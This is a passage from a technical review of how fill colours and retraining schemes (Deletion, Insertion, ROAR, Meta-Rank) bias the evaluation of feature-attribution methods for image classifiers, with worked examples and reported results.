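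ResNet-50's average accuracy was 0.340 when the most salient patches were removed first, but only 0.181 when random patches were removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the shape of the mask. Salient patches tend to lie next to one another and form a single blot, while random patches scatter over the image and form a maze or crossword. Two further results support this explanation. When they used superpixels of roughly equal size instead of squares, random removal did less damage than targeted removal, as one would expect (0.347 against 0.200 with black fill). Random removal also did less damage when they removed squares but stopped ResNet-50 from processing them (0.577 against 0.484).

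The table also shows that a colour's effect depends on how the network was trained. Grey, here the ImageNet mean, did only slightly better than black on the first three networks. But MobileNet-v3 and EfficientNet had been trained on images with grey patches, and for them grey more than doubled the average accuracy under random removal. It also restored the expected order, whereas black still reversed it.

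### Putting a number on the skew

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class with and without the fill. Let $p_c$ be the share of clean images that it assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share after each feature has been removed at random with some fixed probability. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

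$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

It is zero when the two sets of shares are equal. Suppose that a classifier divides 100 clean brain scans evenly between "healthy" and "tumor", and that with black patches it predicts "healthy" for 90 and "tumor" for 10. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. The largest possible value in this example is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, which occurs if the classifier puts every scan in the same class. The order of the two distributions matters, since measuring the clean shares against the filled ones would give 0.51 nats.

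If the clean predictions are spread evenly over $C$ classes, the divergence equals $\ln C - H(q)$, the drop in class entropy. In the example this is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. The divergence is more useful than class entropy when the clean predictions are uneven, as they often are in medicine, because it measures change from the clean shares.

The measure misses changes in opposite directions because they cancel. Suppose the black patches turn 20 of the "tumor" predictions into "healthy" and 20 of the "healthy" predictions into "tumor". The shares are still 50 and 50, so the measure is zero, although 40 of the 100 predictions have changed. It would remain zero even if all 100 changed. A low value therefore shows only that the fill does not favour a class overall, and interpreting it also requires the share of flipped predictions that Jain and colleagues counted. The measure can also be too sensitive.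 If the classifier assigns even one filled image to a class that never occurs among the clean predictions, $p_c$ is zero for that class and the measure becomes infinite.

### From "tumor" to "healthy"

Sridhar and colleagues demonstrate the bias with a vision transformer that they had adapted to brain scans. For one scan, the model correctly predicted "tumor" from the intact image, and it still did so when they kept only some of the relevant patches. But when they set irrelevant patches to zero and left the tumour visible, the prediction changed to "healthy". A removal test would wrongly count those irrelevant patches as evidence for a tumour.

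The same thing happened across the dataset, where the classifier's predictions were balanced on clean scans but shifted towards "healthy" on filled ones. This shift alone is weak evidence of bias, because random patches sometimes cover the tumour, and "healthy" is then a reasonable prediction. Sridhar and colleagues therefore repeated the removals while sparing the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be, and the shift persisted. This makes it much less plausible that covered tumours explain the shift, though sparing the marked outline of the tumour on each scan would rule that out more firmly.

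The classifier here was a transformer, the architecture that did well in Jain and colleagues' tests, so using a transformer does not guarantee protection when researchers paint over patches. On a dataset of chest X-rays, Sridhar and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.170 with black patches and 0.097 with the mean colour, so changing the colour left more than half of the skew.

### Predictions for images made only of fill

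A complete Deletion test ends with an image that contains only fill, and an Insertion test starts with one. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) argue that a classifier should give such an image nearly equal logits for all classes, since it holds no evidence for any of them. With 1,000 classes, each would have a probability of about 0.001. When they gave an ImageNet-trained ResNet images made from eight common kinds of fill, it often predicted a class with high confidence.

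Picard and colleagues explain this by noting that a person who sees a black or grey patch assumes it hides something, whereas a network computes a prediction from the patch as from any other pixels, because it has learned only how its training images relate to their classes. The image that counts as empty therefore depends on the network. To illustrate this, they searched for images that produced no activity in the layer just before the output in each of nine networks, and the images looked very different from one network to another.

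Exactly equal logits may be too strict a standard. The last layer of a network usually adds a separate constant to each logit, so the probabilities can be somewhat uneven even if the layer's input is zero. A confident prediction is harder to justify, and it fixes one end of the curve for every attribution method. Suppose the classifier assigns "elephant" a probability of 0.7 on a plain grey image. Then the Deletion curve for a photograph of an elephant ends at 0.7 under any ranking, even though none of the animal is still visible. For a photograph of a dog, the probability of "dog" ends at 0.3 or below, and part of that fall is due to the grey.

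## How does the fill distort the ranking of attribution methods?

Researchers usually run a remove-and-classify test to compare attribution methods, so a biased prediction matters to them only if it affects the comparison. The fill can distort the comparison by making the classifier fail so early in the removal that all methods score alike, or by doing more damage with some methods' masks than with others'.

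An early breakdown hides real differences. Suppose that the classifier gives the dog photograph a probability of 0.9, and that painting over any quarter of the image lowers it to 0.1. Every method's curve is then 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and every method scores

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{4}(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.20$$

Perfect, random and reversed rankings all get the same score. Real classifiers seldom collapse this abruptly, so the differences between methods usually shrink rather than vanish. A researcher may still conclude that the methods are about equally good.

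The fill can change which attribution method wins if it disrupts the classifier more under one method's masks than under another's. Balasubramanian and Feizi's results suggest that scattered holes disrupt a convolutional network more than one connected hole of the same total area. Attribution methods differ in how scattered their masks are. Grad-CAM's coarse grid produces compact masks, whereas the gradient method scores single pixels and tends to produce speckled ones. Suppose a method with compact masks ranks pixels better than a method with scattered masks. If only the loss of content counted, the compact method's curve might be 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, with an area of 0.425, and the scattered method's 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, with an area of 0.50. If the scattered holes lower the classifier's probability by another 0.2 at each of the three middle steps, the scattered method's area falls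 to 0.35 and it wins the Deletion test despite its worse ranking. In an Insertion test, the same effect would count against the scattered method, because the holes would keep the probability low for longer.

### Four explanations that the test could not tell apart

Jain and colleagues found what looks like an early breakdown in a top-K test, which removes the K highest-ranked patches from each image and counts how many images keep their original prediction. An explanation scores higher the faster the predictions flip.

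They tested LIME explanations on ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-S. They ran LIME with 1,000 random masks per image, painting the hidden patches black for the ResNet and dropping their tokens for the transformer, and removed patches in the same way during the test. Each network faced four explanations:

- LIME's explanation of that network
- LIME's explanation of a twin, with the same architecture but a different random seed in training
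- LIME's explanation of the other architecture
- random scores

If the test works, the network's own explanation should flip the most predictions and the random scores should flip the fewest. The transformer's results followed this pattern. Its own explanation flipped the most, its twin's came second, and the ResNet's explanation and the random scores flipped few. On ResNet-50, all four flipped predictions at roughly the same rate.

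Jain and colleagues blame the fill used in the test, which they think affected the ResNet's predictions more than the importance of the removed patches did. The random scores support this view, because they contain no information about the network yet flipped its predictions about as fast as any explanation did. That left a good explanation little room to do better. However, LIME also blacks out patches when it computes its scores, so its explanations of the ResNet may already have been poor. The experiment cannot show whether the test was insensitive, the explanations were bad, or both. When the researchers used a ResNet they had trained on images with half the patches blacked out, its own explanation did best, but this training would have improved LIME's scores as well as the test.

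Another method learns a mask for each image by searching for a small region whose removal lowers the class score. On ResNet-50, the test could not distinguish its masks from random ones either. This method also uses a black fill, so the result is ambiguous in the same way. With superpixels instead of squares, the explanations were again harder to tell apart on the ResNet than on the transformer.

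### LIME with eight colours

Jain and colleagues also measured how much the fill changes LIME's output. They computed each explanation once with each of eight fill colours, setting the red, green and blue channels to either zero or full brightness, which gives black, white and six saturated colours. They compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours, averaging over 10,000 images.

They used the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. If two explanations share 10 of their top 20 patches, the similarity is 10/30, or 0.33. Two random selections of 20 patches from 196 share about two on average, which gives a similarity of about 0.05.

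ResNet-50's explanations were almost as inconsistent across fill colours as random explanations. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because a dropped token has no colour, so their agreement isn't evidence that they were correct. Saturated red and green are unusual fills, and explanations computed with black, grey and the dataset mean might agree more closely.

LIME's rank can therefore depend on the fill in two ways, because a researcher chooses a fill colour when computing the explanation and again when testing it. For a network as sensitive as this ResNet, LIME with a black fill is practically a different method from LIME with a yellow fill.

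### When random erasing beats a real method

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, developed CALM, an attribution method based on class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. CALM represents the location of the decisive evidence as an explicit unknown, which the classifier learns to infer during training. To compare CALM with other methods, they erased the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and plotted the classifier's accuracy relative to its accuracy after erasing $k$ random pixels. A curve below the random level means the method found pixels that mattered more than average.

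For the highest-ranked pixels, CALM's curve fell far below the random level, while SmoothGrad's fell less. As $k$ grew, however, most methods ended up above the random level, meaning that erasing their highest-ranked pixels left the classifier more accurate than erasing random ones.

If erasing only removes information, it is surprising for a method's accuracy curve to rise above the curve for random erasing. Once 70 per cent of the pixels are gone, a reasonable ranking leaves the least important 30 per cent, while random erasing leaves an average 30 per cent, which should contain more evidence. Poor ranking among the unimportant pixels is one possible explanation, but it would normally raise a curve only to the random level. To rise above that level, a method would have to place useful pixels near the bottom more often than chance.

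The pattern of the holes is a more likely explanation. Random erasing scatters holes and edges over the whole image, while a method such as CAM erases large connected areas and leaves others intact. Balasubramanian and Feizi saw the same reversal with black squares on ResNet-50, and it disappeared when they stopped the network from processing the squares.

The random ordering is therefore an imperfect control. Its masks are about as scattered as masks can be, so the fill may lower the classifier's accuracy more for the control than for the methods under test. A method with compact masks can fall behind the random ordering even though its ranking is better than chance, and when it does come out ahead, its lead understates how good the ranking is.

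### The fill can decide the winner in a linear model

So far, the distortions have come from networks that react badly to the fill. But the choice of fill can change the winner even when the model reacts perfectly well. Take the model

$$f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2$$

at the input $x = (3, 1)$, where the output is 5. The gradient method scores the features by their weights, 1 and 2, and so ranks $x_2$ first. Gradient times input scores them 3 and 2, and so ranks $x_1$ first.

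With a zero fill, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 3 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 2. Now suppose that the averages of the two features in the training data are 2.5 and 0, and use these as the fill. Removing $x_1$ then lowers the output by only 0.5, while removing $x_2$ still lowers it by 2. The Deletion areas reverse as well:

| Fill | Drop from removing $x_1$ | Drop from removing $x_2$ | Area with $x_1$ first | Area with $x_2$ first | Winner |
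|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.75 | Gradient times input |
| Means (2.5, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 4.125 | 3.375 | Gradient |

Both results are correct because the two fills measure importance relative to different reference points. The value 3 is far from zero but close to the average of 2.5, so $x_1$ matters a great deal compared with zero and very little compared with a typical input. A test with only one fill therefore cannot show which method is more faithful in general.

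The same reasoning works for any number of features. Let $w_i$ be the weight of feature $i$ and $b_i$ its fill value, and let $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_d$ be the order of removal. The sum of the outputs after each removal is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} f_k = d\,f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}(x_{u_i}-b_{u_i})$$

The factor $d-i+1$ appears because the first feature removed is missing from all $d$ outputs, the second from $d-1$, and so on. The sum is therefore smallest when the features with the largest values of $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ are removed first.

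Picard and colleagues prove two propositions of this kind. In the first, the model is linear and the fill is zero, so the best order depends on $w_i x_i$. Gradient times input, occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients rank features by this product if they use zero as their baseline, so all four achieve the lowest possible Deletion score. The gradient method and SmoothGrad return only the weights, and generally do worse.

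In the second proposition, the fill adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. Picard and colleagues conclude that the gradient method and SmoothGrad are now optimal, but their sign is reversed. The added number averages 0.5, so removing feature $i$ raises the expected output by $w_i/2$. Removing the features with the smallest weights first therefore gives the lowest score, but the gradient method removes those with the largest weights first. In the example with two features, the gradient method's expected outputs are 5, 6 and 6.5, for an area of 5.875, while the other order gives 5, 5.5 and 6.5, for an area of 5.625. The proposition would hold if the random number were subtracted instead.

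Even with the correction, the best order under this fill depends only on the weights, whereas under a zero fill it also depends on the feature values. So no single ranking can be optimal for both fills on every input.

### Rankings under eleven fills

To see how much this matters for deep networks, Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the Deletion test with different fills, 11 in all, which belong to four groups:

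- Gaussian or uniform noise
- a single value, such as zero, the mean or the median
- local fills, which use a region's average colour or shuffle its pixels
- spectral fills, which keep part of the image's frequency content

The Deletion ranking changed markedly from one fill to another. A researcher who wanted to promote one method could therefore look for a fill that favoured it. The ranking was just as unreliable on a vision transformer, in a test that used nine fills and 6,000 explanations.

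Some of this disagreement is expected, because the fills remove different information. Shuffling the pixels of a region destroys its shapes but keeps its colours, so a classifier that recognises oranges by their colour would lose little useful information. The disagreement is still a problem for anyone who reports a single Deletion score as a measure of faithfulness, because the score also depends on the fill.

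### Why Insertion looks more stable

Insertion produced much steadier rankings than Deletion on ResNet-50, in a comparison of 14,000 explanations. On the vision transformer, Insertion's rankings were slightly unstable. The linear model doesn't explain why Insertion and Deletion differ. In that model, if both tests use the same fill, the order that is best for Deletion is also best for Insertion, so Insertion should depend on the fill just as much.

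To find the reason, Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each test's altered images were for the network. They compared the network's internal features for each altered image with those for the nearest training image. On average, 80 per cent of the area under the Insertion curve came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the area under the Deletion curve came from images much closer to the training data.

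The shape of the Deletion curve explains the second result. The curve is high only at the start, when most of the image is intact. In the earlier example, method A's Deletion curve was 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first two steps contributed 79 per cent of the area. An Insertion test starts from an image made only of fill, and the fill still covers much of the image when the probability begins to rise.

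According to Picard and colleagues, Insertion therefore favours methods that need the fewest steps to turn the filled image into one that resembles the network's training data. For example, restoring a dog's whole head probably makes the image recognisable to the network sooner than restoring the same number of scattered pixels. If the same methods do this fastest with every fill, the ranking will be stable, but it will partly measure how the network responds to images unlike its training data. A stable ranking is then only weak evidence that Insertion measures faithfulness.

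This explanation is plausible but could be tested more directly. If it is right, computing the area over only the later steps, where the images are closer to normal, should make the Insertion ranking less stable. The 80 per cent figure also depends on the chosen cutoff between familiar and unfamiliar images, because the distance to the nearest training image is continuous.

Deletion uses more familiar images, but its rankings depend heavily on the fill, so choosing it instead does not solve the problem. Picard and colleagues argue that Deletion could become reliable with a fill that removes information precisely, and they propose one.

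### Methods that use the same fill as the test

The formula for linear models also shows how a method can benefit from using the same fill as the test. With a baseline $b$, Integrated Gradients gives feature $i$ a score of exactly $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, which determines the best removal order when the test also uses $b$ as its fill. In a linear model, no other method can therefore score better than Integrated Gradients on a Deletion test whose fill matches its baseline.

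This guarantee does not hold for deep networks, but a method is still likely to have a smaller advantage when the test uses its own fill. RISE, for example, may have had this advantage in its original Deletion test, which used the same fill as RISE.

A method's baseline can legitimately also serve as the test's fill. If a radiologist wants to know what distinguishes a scan from an empty black image, both the method and the test should use black. It becomes a problem when researchers compare methods that have different baselines, use one method's baseline as the fill and present the top-scoring method as the most faithful overall.

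### Methods trained to do well in the test

Two methods from 2026 optimise the score itself. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) introduces Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to predict heat maps for a frozen classifier. Each training step keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels of an image for a random $k$, replaces the rest with a fill and adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the originally predicted class. Averaged over all values of $k$, this probability is the area under the Insertion curve.

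During Ra-NEM's training, the fill was picked at random from zero, a blur and random noise. The main evaluation subtracted the Deletion area from the Insertion area, using zero as the fill for Deletion and a blur for Insertion. Training had therefore included both of the test's fills, but not the 1,000 test images. Averaged over four ImageNet classifiers, Ra-NEM scored 0.494, RISE 0.422 and Integrated Gradients 0.374. Although Ra-NEM was trained for this score, it came fifth on VGG-16, 0.139 behind RISE.

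Møller and colleagues also varied the fill for one classifier, ConvNeXt:

| Fill in the test | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order with all three fills, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with zero to 0.063 with a blur. Møller and colleagues argue that training with several fills and random values of $k$ keeps the method from depending on one version of the test, which is a reasonable precaution. However, the noise, zero and blur fills in the table are the same kinds used in training, so we can't tell from these results how Ra-NEM would do with an unfamiliar fill. It may also have learned to exploit weaknesses that all three fills expose, such as the classifier's reaction to holes.

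Some of their other checks do not depend on the fill. Ra-NEM's heat maps changed almost completely when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, so the maps do not reflect only the objects in the picture. But a method could pass this check and still be tuned to the fill.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, take a similar approach with AHA, a method that learns to lower the Deletion area and raise the Insertion area. They warn that an explainer trained on single pixels could exploit fine-grained artefacts that target the weaknesses of a particular architecture. To prevent this, they ranked larger regions during training, varied the regions' size and position at random, and penalised isolated peaks in the heat map. They acknowledge that the objective is sensitive to the choice of fill.

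AHA came first in a test with a different fill, which is some evidence that it has not merely learned to exploit constant fills. Schinagl and colleagues compared four methods on 5,000 images using ROAD, a test that fills removed pixels from their neighbours and adds noise. They measured the gap between the LeRF and MoRF scores, where a larger gap is better. AHA scored 0.555, just ahead of TIS (0.543), which removes sets of tokens and does not optimise the score.

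MDA is an older method that searches for the best-scoring ranking separately for each image. With its recommended fills, black for Deletion and a blur for Insertion, it beat TIS by 0.624 to 0.565, but under ROAD it lost by 0.498 to 0.543 on the same 5,000 images. This reversal is consistent with MDA fitting its rankings partly to the recommended fills, although the two tests may differ in other ways too.

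A high score is therefore weaker evidence for a method that optimises the score than for other methods, whose workings are at least partly independent of the test. Evidence for Ra-NEM, AHA and MDA has to come mainly from measures and fills that were not used in their optimisation.

### Can averaging over many tests even out the bias?

If each test has its own bias, averaging over many tests might cancel the biases out. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) built Meta-Rank, a benchmark that combines rankings from many settings. They tested eight attribution methods on 13 network-dataset pairs, drawn from six convolutional networks and four datasets of everyday objects, food, scenes and aerial images. They tested each pair with both MoRF and LeRF removal, which gave 26 test cases.

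The rankings varied greatly between cases. The researchers compared them with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, and called a value above 0.8 strong. Of the 18 correlations in each comparison, 2 were strong when only the network changed and 5 when only the dataset changed. None of the nine correlations between MoRF and LeRF was strong, a disagreement that ROAD's designers trace to the shape of the mask. The rankings hardly changed between versions of the same network saved at different points in training, so the other differences are probably not just random noise.

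Not all of this variation is bias. A method that works well on one architecture may be less faithful on another, in which case the rankings should differ. Duan and colleagues tried ROAD's fill instead in four cases, and it did not produce strong correlations either.

Meta-Rank merges the 26 rankings by counting how often each method beats each of the others. If method A beats method B in 20 of the 26 cases, the log-odds are

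$$\ln\frac{20/26}{6/26} = \ln\frac{20}{6} \approx 1.20$$

The benchmark then scores each method so that the differences between scores match these log-odds. Gradient times input came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07.

Duan and colleagues say that missingness bias is hard to remove and differs between cases, but they believe that more diverse cases neutralise it. They did not test this belief, and there is a simple reason to doubt it. Let $t$ be the true advantage of method A over method B, $b$ the part of the bias that all cases share and $e_j$ the part that is specific to case $j$. The average measured advantage over $n$ cases is

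$$\bar{d} = t + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j$$

If the specific errors are independent and average zero, their typical contribution shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5, over 26 cases, but the shared bias $b$ does not shrink. Meta-Rank's main results cover different datasets, networks and removal orders but use the same fill, so if the fill favors a method in most cases, that advantage remains in the final score.

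The two winning methods are both optimal for a zero fill in a linear model. They may have won because they are more faithful, or because the way of removing features suited them across the benchmark. Averaging over several fills would help separate these explanations.

### Subtracting one score from the other

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) proposed the symmetric relevance gain, which subtracts the MoRF area from the LeRF area. When both curves use the same fill, this equals Insertion minus Deletion. The subtraction cancels any damage that lowers both curves equally. In the earlier example, method A had a LeRF area of 0.50 and a MoRF area of 0.30. If the fill lowered every intermediate probability by 0.1, the areas would fall to 0.425 and 0.225, but the difference would still be 0.20.

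The cancellation is incomplete when the damage depends on the mask. For example, if a method's attributions are compact, the test first removes one patch from the middle of the image in MoRF order, but may remove scattered pieces of the background in LeRF order. If removing the scattered pieces does more damage, the LeRF curve falls further than the MoRF curve, and the method gets a lower score for a reason unrelated to how it ranked the pixels.

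Picard and colleagues report that Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff found that the combined score made the ranking of six attribution methods more stable. Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 methods and 10 fills on a ResNet-50, and found the combined score as unstable as Deletion and Insertion. They attribute the earlier result to a narrow choice of fills, none of which removes much information.

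Schinagl and colleagues, however, found that the fill had little effect on the ranking. They tested nine methods, including two versions of AHA, on a vision transformer with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The order by Insertion minus Deletion was the same with black, the mean colour and a blur. Even in the Deletion ranking, only two neighbouring methods changed places.

The two sets of results are compatible. The ranking was stable across three common fills on a transformer, an architecture that Jain and colleagues found less sensitive to painted patches. It changed in tests on a convolutional network with a wider range of fills, including noise and shuffled pixels. A ranking that holds for black, grey and a blur may therefore change under other fills or on another network, so a claim that one method beats another should specify the fills and networks for which it holds.

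## Does retraining the classifier remove the bias?

A black patch misleads a classifier partly because the classifier never saw one in training. An obvious remedy is to train it on images that already contain the fill. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed such a test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that a fill is uninformative only if the classifier has learned to treat it as uninformative.

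### How ROAR works

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training image and every test image.
3. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels with the mean of each colour channel.
4. Train a new network with the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
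6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 five times and average the accuracies, because training runs differ slightly.

Hooker and colleagues trained new networks on images with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels removed. As in an ordinary Deletion test, lower accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method. But each network's training images contain as much fill as its test images, so low accuracy should mean that information is missing.

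Retraining makes a large difference when pixels are removed at random. A ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68 per cent on intact ImageNet photographs, but only 0.5 per cent when a random 90 per cent of the pixels were filled in. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Retraining therefore recovered more than four fifths of the lost accuracy, so most of the loss did not come from missing information. The misleading fill did not cause all of the recovered loss either, because retraining also taught the new networks to recognise objects from scattered pixels, which the original network had never needed to do.

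### A dataset with known answers

To check ROAR against a known answer, Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 16 features, of which only four are informative. The value of feature $i$ is

$$x_i = 0.1\,a_i z + d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon_i$$

The label depends only on whether the signal $z$ is positive. The weight $a_i$ is nonzero only for the first four features, so only those four depend on $z$. All the features share the noise $\eta$, with strength $d_i$ in feature $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ adds a little more noise. The researchers fitted a linear model by least squares and removed the features in the correct order, in random order and in the worst order, which starts with the 12 uninformative features.

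Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when features were removed in the worst order, so a completely wrong ranking looked good. When the classifier was retrained, accuracy stayed level until 75 per cent of the features had been removed and the informative ones started to go. Hooker and colleagues conclude that ROAR is much better at exposing a bad ranking.

The example supports retraining less clearly than it seems to. In a linear model, changing a feature affects the output only if the feature has a non-zero weight, so the quick fall shows that the original model used the uninformative features. These features are useful because they reveal $\eta$, which the model can then subtract from the other features.

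A version with three features shows this more clearly. Let $x_1 = z + \eta$, $x_2 = z + 2\eta$ and $x_3 = \eta$, where $z$ and $\eta$ are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, and the label is the sign of $z$. Suppose the model has learned $f = x_1 - x_3$, which equals $z$ and is always right. The feature $x_3$ alone holds no information about the label, but replacing it with its mean of 0 leaves $z + \eta$, which has the correct sign only 75 per cent of the time. A model retrained on the other two features can use $2x_1 - x_2$, which also equals $z$, so accuracy returns to 100 per cent. ROAR would therefore count $x_3$ as unimportant. That is correct for the dataset but wrong for the original model, for which a faithful attribution would give $x_3$ a high score.

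### Which methods did better than random?

Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 estimators of importance on three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). Most were variants of the gradient method, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, which is a gradient method that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network. As controls, they used a random ordering and a Sobel filter, which highlights edges in an image without consulting the network at all. The accuracies with 90 per cent of the pixels removed were:

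| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The three basic methods did worse than random removal and worse than the edge filter on every dataset. SmoothGrad did not help: on Birdsnap it left an accuracy of 65.02 per cent, close to the 66.65 per cent for intact images. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, on the other hand, did far better than random. (The table shows the versions of both that use plain gradients.)

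The two successful methods differ from SmoothGrad only in how they combine the gradient maps of the noisy copies. SmoothGrad averages the gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. If a pixel's gradients in four noisy copies are 2, −2, 2 and −2, SmoothGrad gives it a score of 0 and the other two methods give it 4. A second pixel, with a gradient of 0.5 in every copy, gets 0.5 from SmoothGrad, 0.25 from SmoothGrad-Squared and 0 from VarGrad. SmoothGrad therefore ranks the second pixel above the first, and the other two methods do the reverse.

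Squaring alone explains only a small part of the gain. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the basic methods without adding noise, the methods did slightly better than random. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods remove pixels spread over the image. They did not determine why these two methods succeeded.

### Is the retrained network a fair substitute?

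ROAR measures the accuracy of newly trained networks, but the attributions it tests explain the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the test by considering each possible outcome. If accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it does not drop, either the removed pixels were uninformative or the remaining pixels carry the same information.

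Retraining can also give a faithful attribution a bad score. If a classifier separates huskies from wolves by whether the background is snow or grass, a faithful attribution ranks the background first. ROAR then removes the background from every image and trains a new network, which learns to tell the animals apart by their faces. Its accuracy stays high, so the attribution scores badly.

Hooker and colleagues reply that a researcher can detect redundancy by removing more and more pixels, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. This works if the attribution ranks all the copies highly. But the original husky classifier ignores the faces, so a faithful attribution ranks them near the bottom, and accuracy drops sharply only when nearly all the pixels have been removed.

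They do exclude models that ignore some features outright (such as decision stumps, which use a single feature) and would therefore need new attributions after each retraining. They consider this step unnecessary for deep networks, in which every pixel can contribute to the prediction. However, a deep network may learn to rely on one cue and largely neglect another, as the husky classifier does.

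The amount of computation is also a serious obstacle. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets, half of them for a reversed version of the test that keeps the top-ranked pixels, and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. Jain and colleagues needed around 20 hours on four graphics processors to train one ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At that speed, the 900 ImageNet networks alone would take about two years on one such machine. Computing the attributions adds to the total because ROAR needs them for the training images as well. SmoothGrad combined with Integrated Gradients, for example, took 15 × 25 = 375 gradient computations for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

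### The information that negative scores leave behind

Integrated Gradients has a sound theoretical basis, so it is surprising that it does worse than random. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) attribute this result to the test. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with strongly negative scores stay in the image until the end. A negative score means that a pixel counts against the predicted class, usually because it is evidence for another class. Such pixels can still help a new network classify the image, a problem that Cai and colleagues call the Sign issue.

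Suppose whiskers are visible in 80 of 100 cat photographs and 60 of 100 dog photographs. Guessing "cat" when whiskers are visible and "dog" otherwise is right for 120 of the 200 photographs, or 60 per cent. The original classifier treats whiskers as evidence for "cat", so they get positive scores in the cat photographs and negative scores in the dog photographs. ROAR therefore removes them from the cats and leaves them on the dogs. Visible whiskers now always mean "dog". A new network that learns to guess "dog" when whiskers are visible and "cat" otherwise is right for 60 dogs and all 100 cats, or 80 per cent, so the removal has made whiskers a better clue.

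Cai and colleagues present this increase as a theorem, but their proof uses an approximation, and the increase is not guaranteed. If whiskers were visible in all 100 cat photographs and only 10 dog photographs, the accuracy of the best rule would fall from 95 per cent before the removal to 55 per cent after it. The Sign issue is therefore a risk whose size depends on the data.

Pixels that support the predicted class can also get negative scores if the attribution explains the probability instead of the logit. The logits from earlier, 4 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "sofa", give "dog" a probability of 0.84. Suppose that without the animal's fur they would be 3.5, 0 and 1, which would give "dog" a probability of 0.90. The fur raises the "dog" logit by 0.5 but lowers its probability, because it raises the "cat" logit by 2. An accurate attribution for the probability would give the fur a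 negative score, so ROAR would leave much of the dog visible.

Hooker and colleagues' results fit this account. When Integrated Gradients ranked the pixels in Birdsnap images, networks trained on only the lowest-ranked tenth reached 60.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.64 per cent for the highest-ranked tenth and about 38 per cent for a random tenth. Both ends of the ranking were therefore much more informative than a random tenth, as expected if large scores of either sign mark useful pixels. Some of the accuracy may instead come from the outline of the removed area, which can itself reveal the class.

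### Keeping the top features instead of removing them

Removing the largest scores first, whether positive or negative, avoids the Sign issue. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest and retrain, so higher accuracy is better. This tests only whether the features a method found are useful, while removing them tests whether it found all the useful information in the image. Keeping them seems a fairer test of a method that explains one particular network. In the husky example, this test would keep the snowy backgrounds, and the new network would do well with them.

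The extended version of their paper (2025) gives the accuracies for both tests on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two collections of small photographs:

| Dataset | Test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Remove top 90% (lower is better) | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| MNIST | Keep top 10% (higher is better) | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
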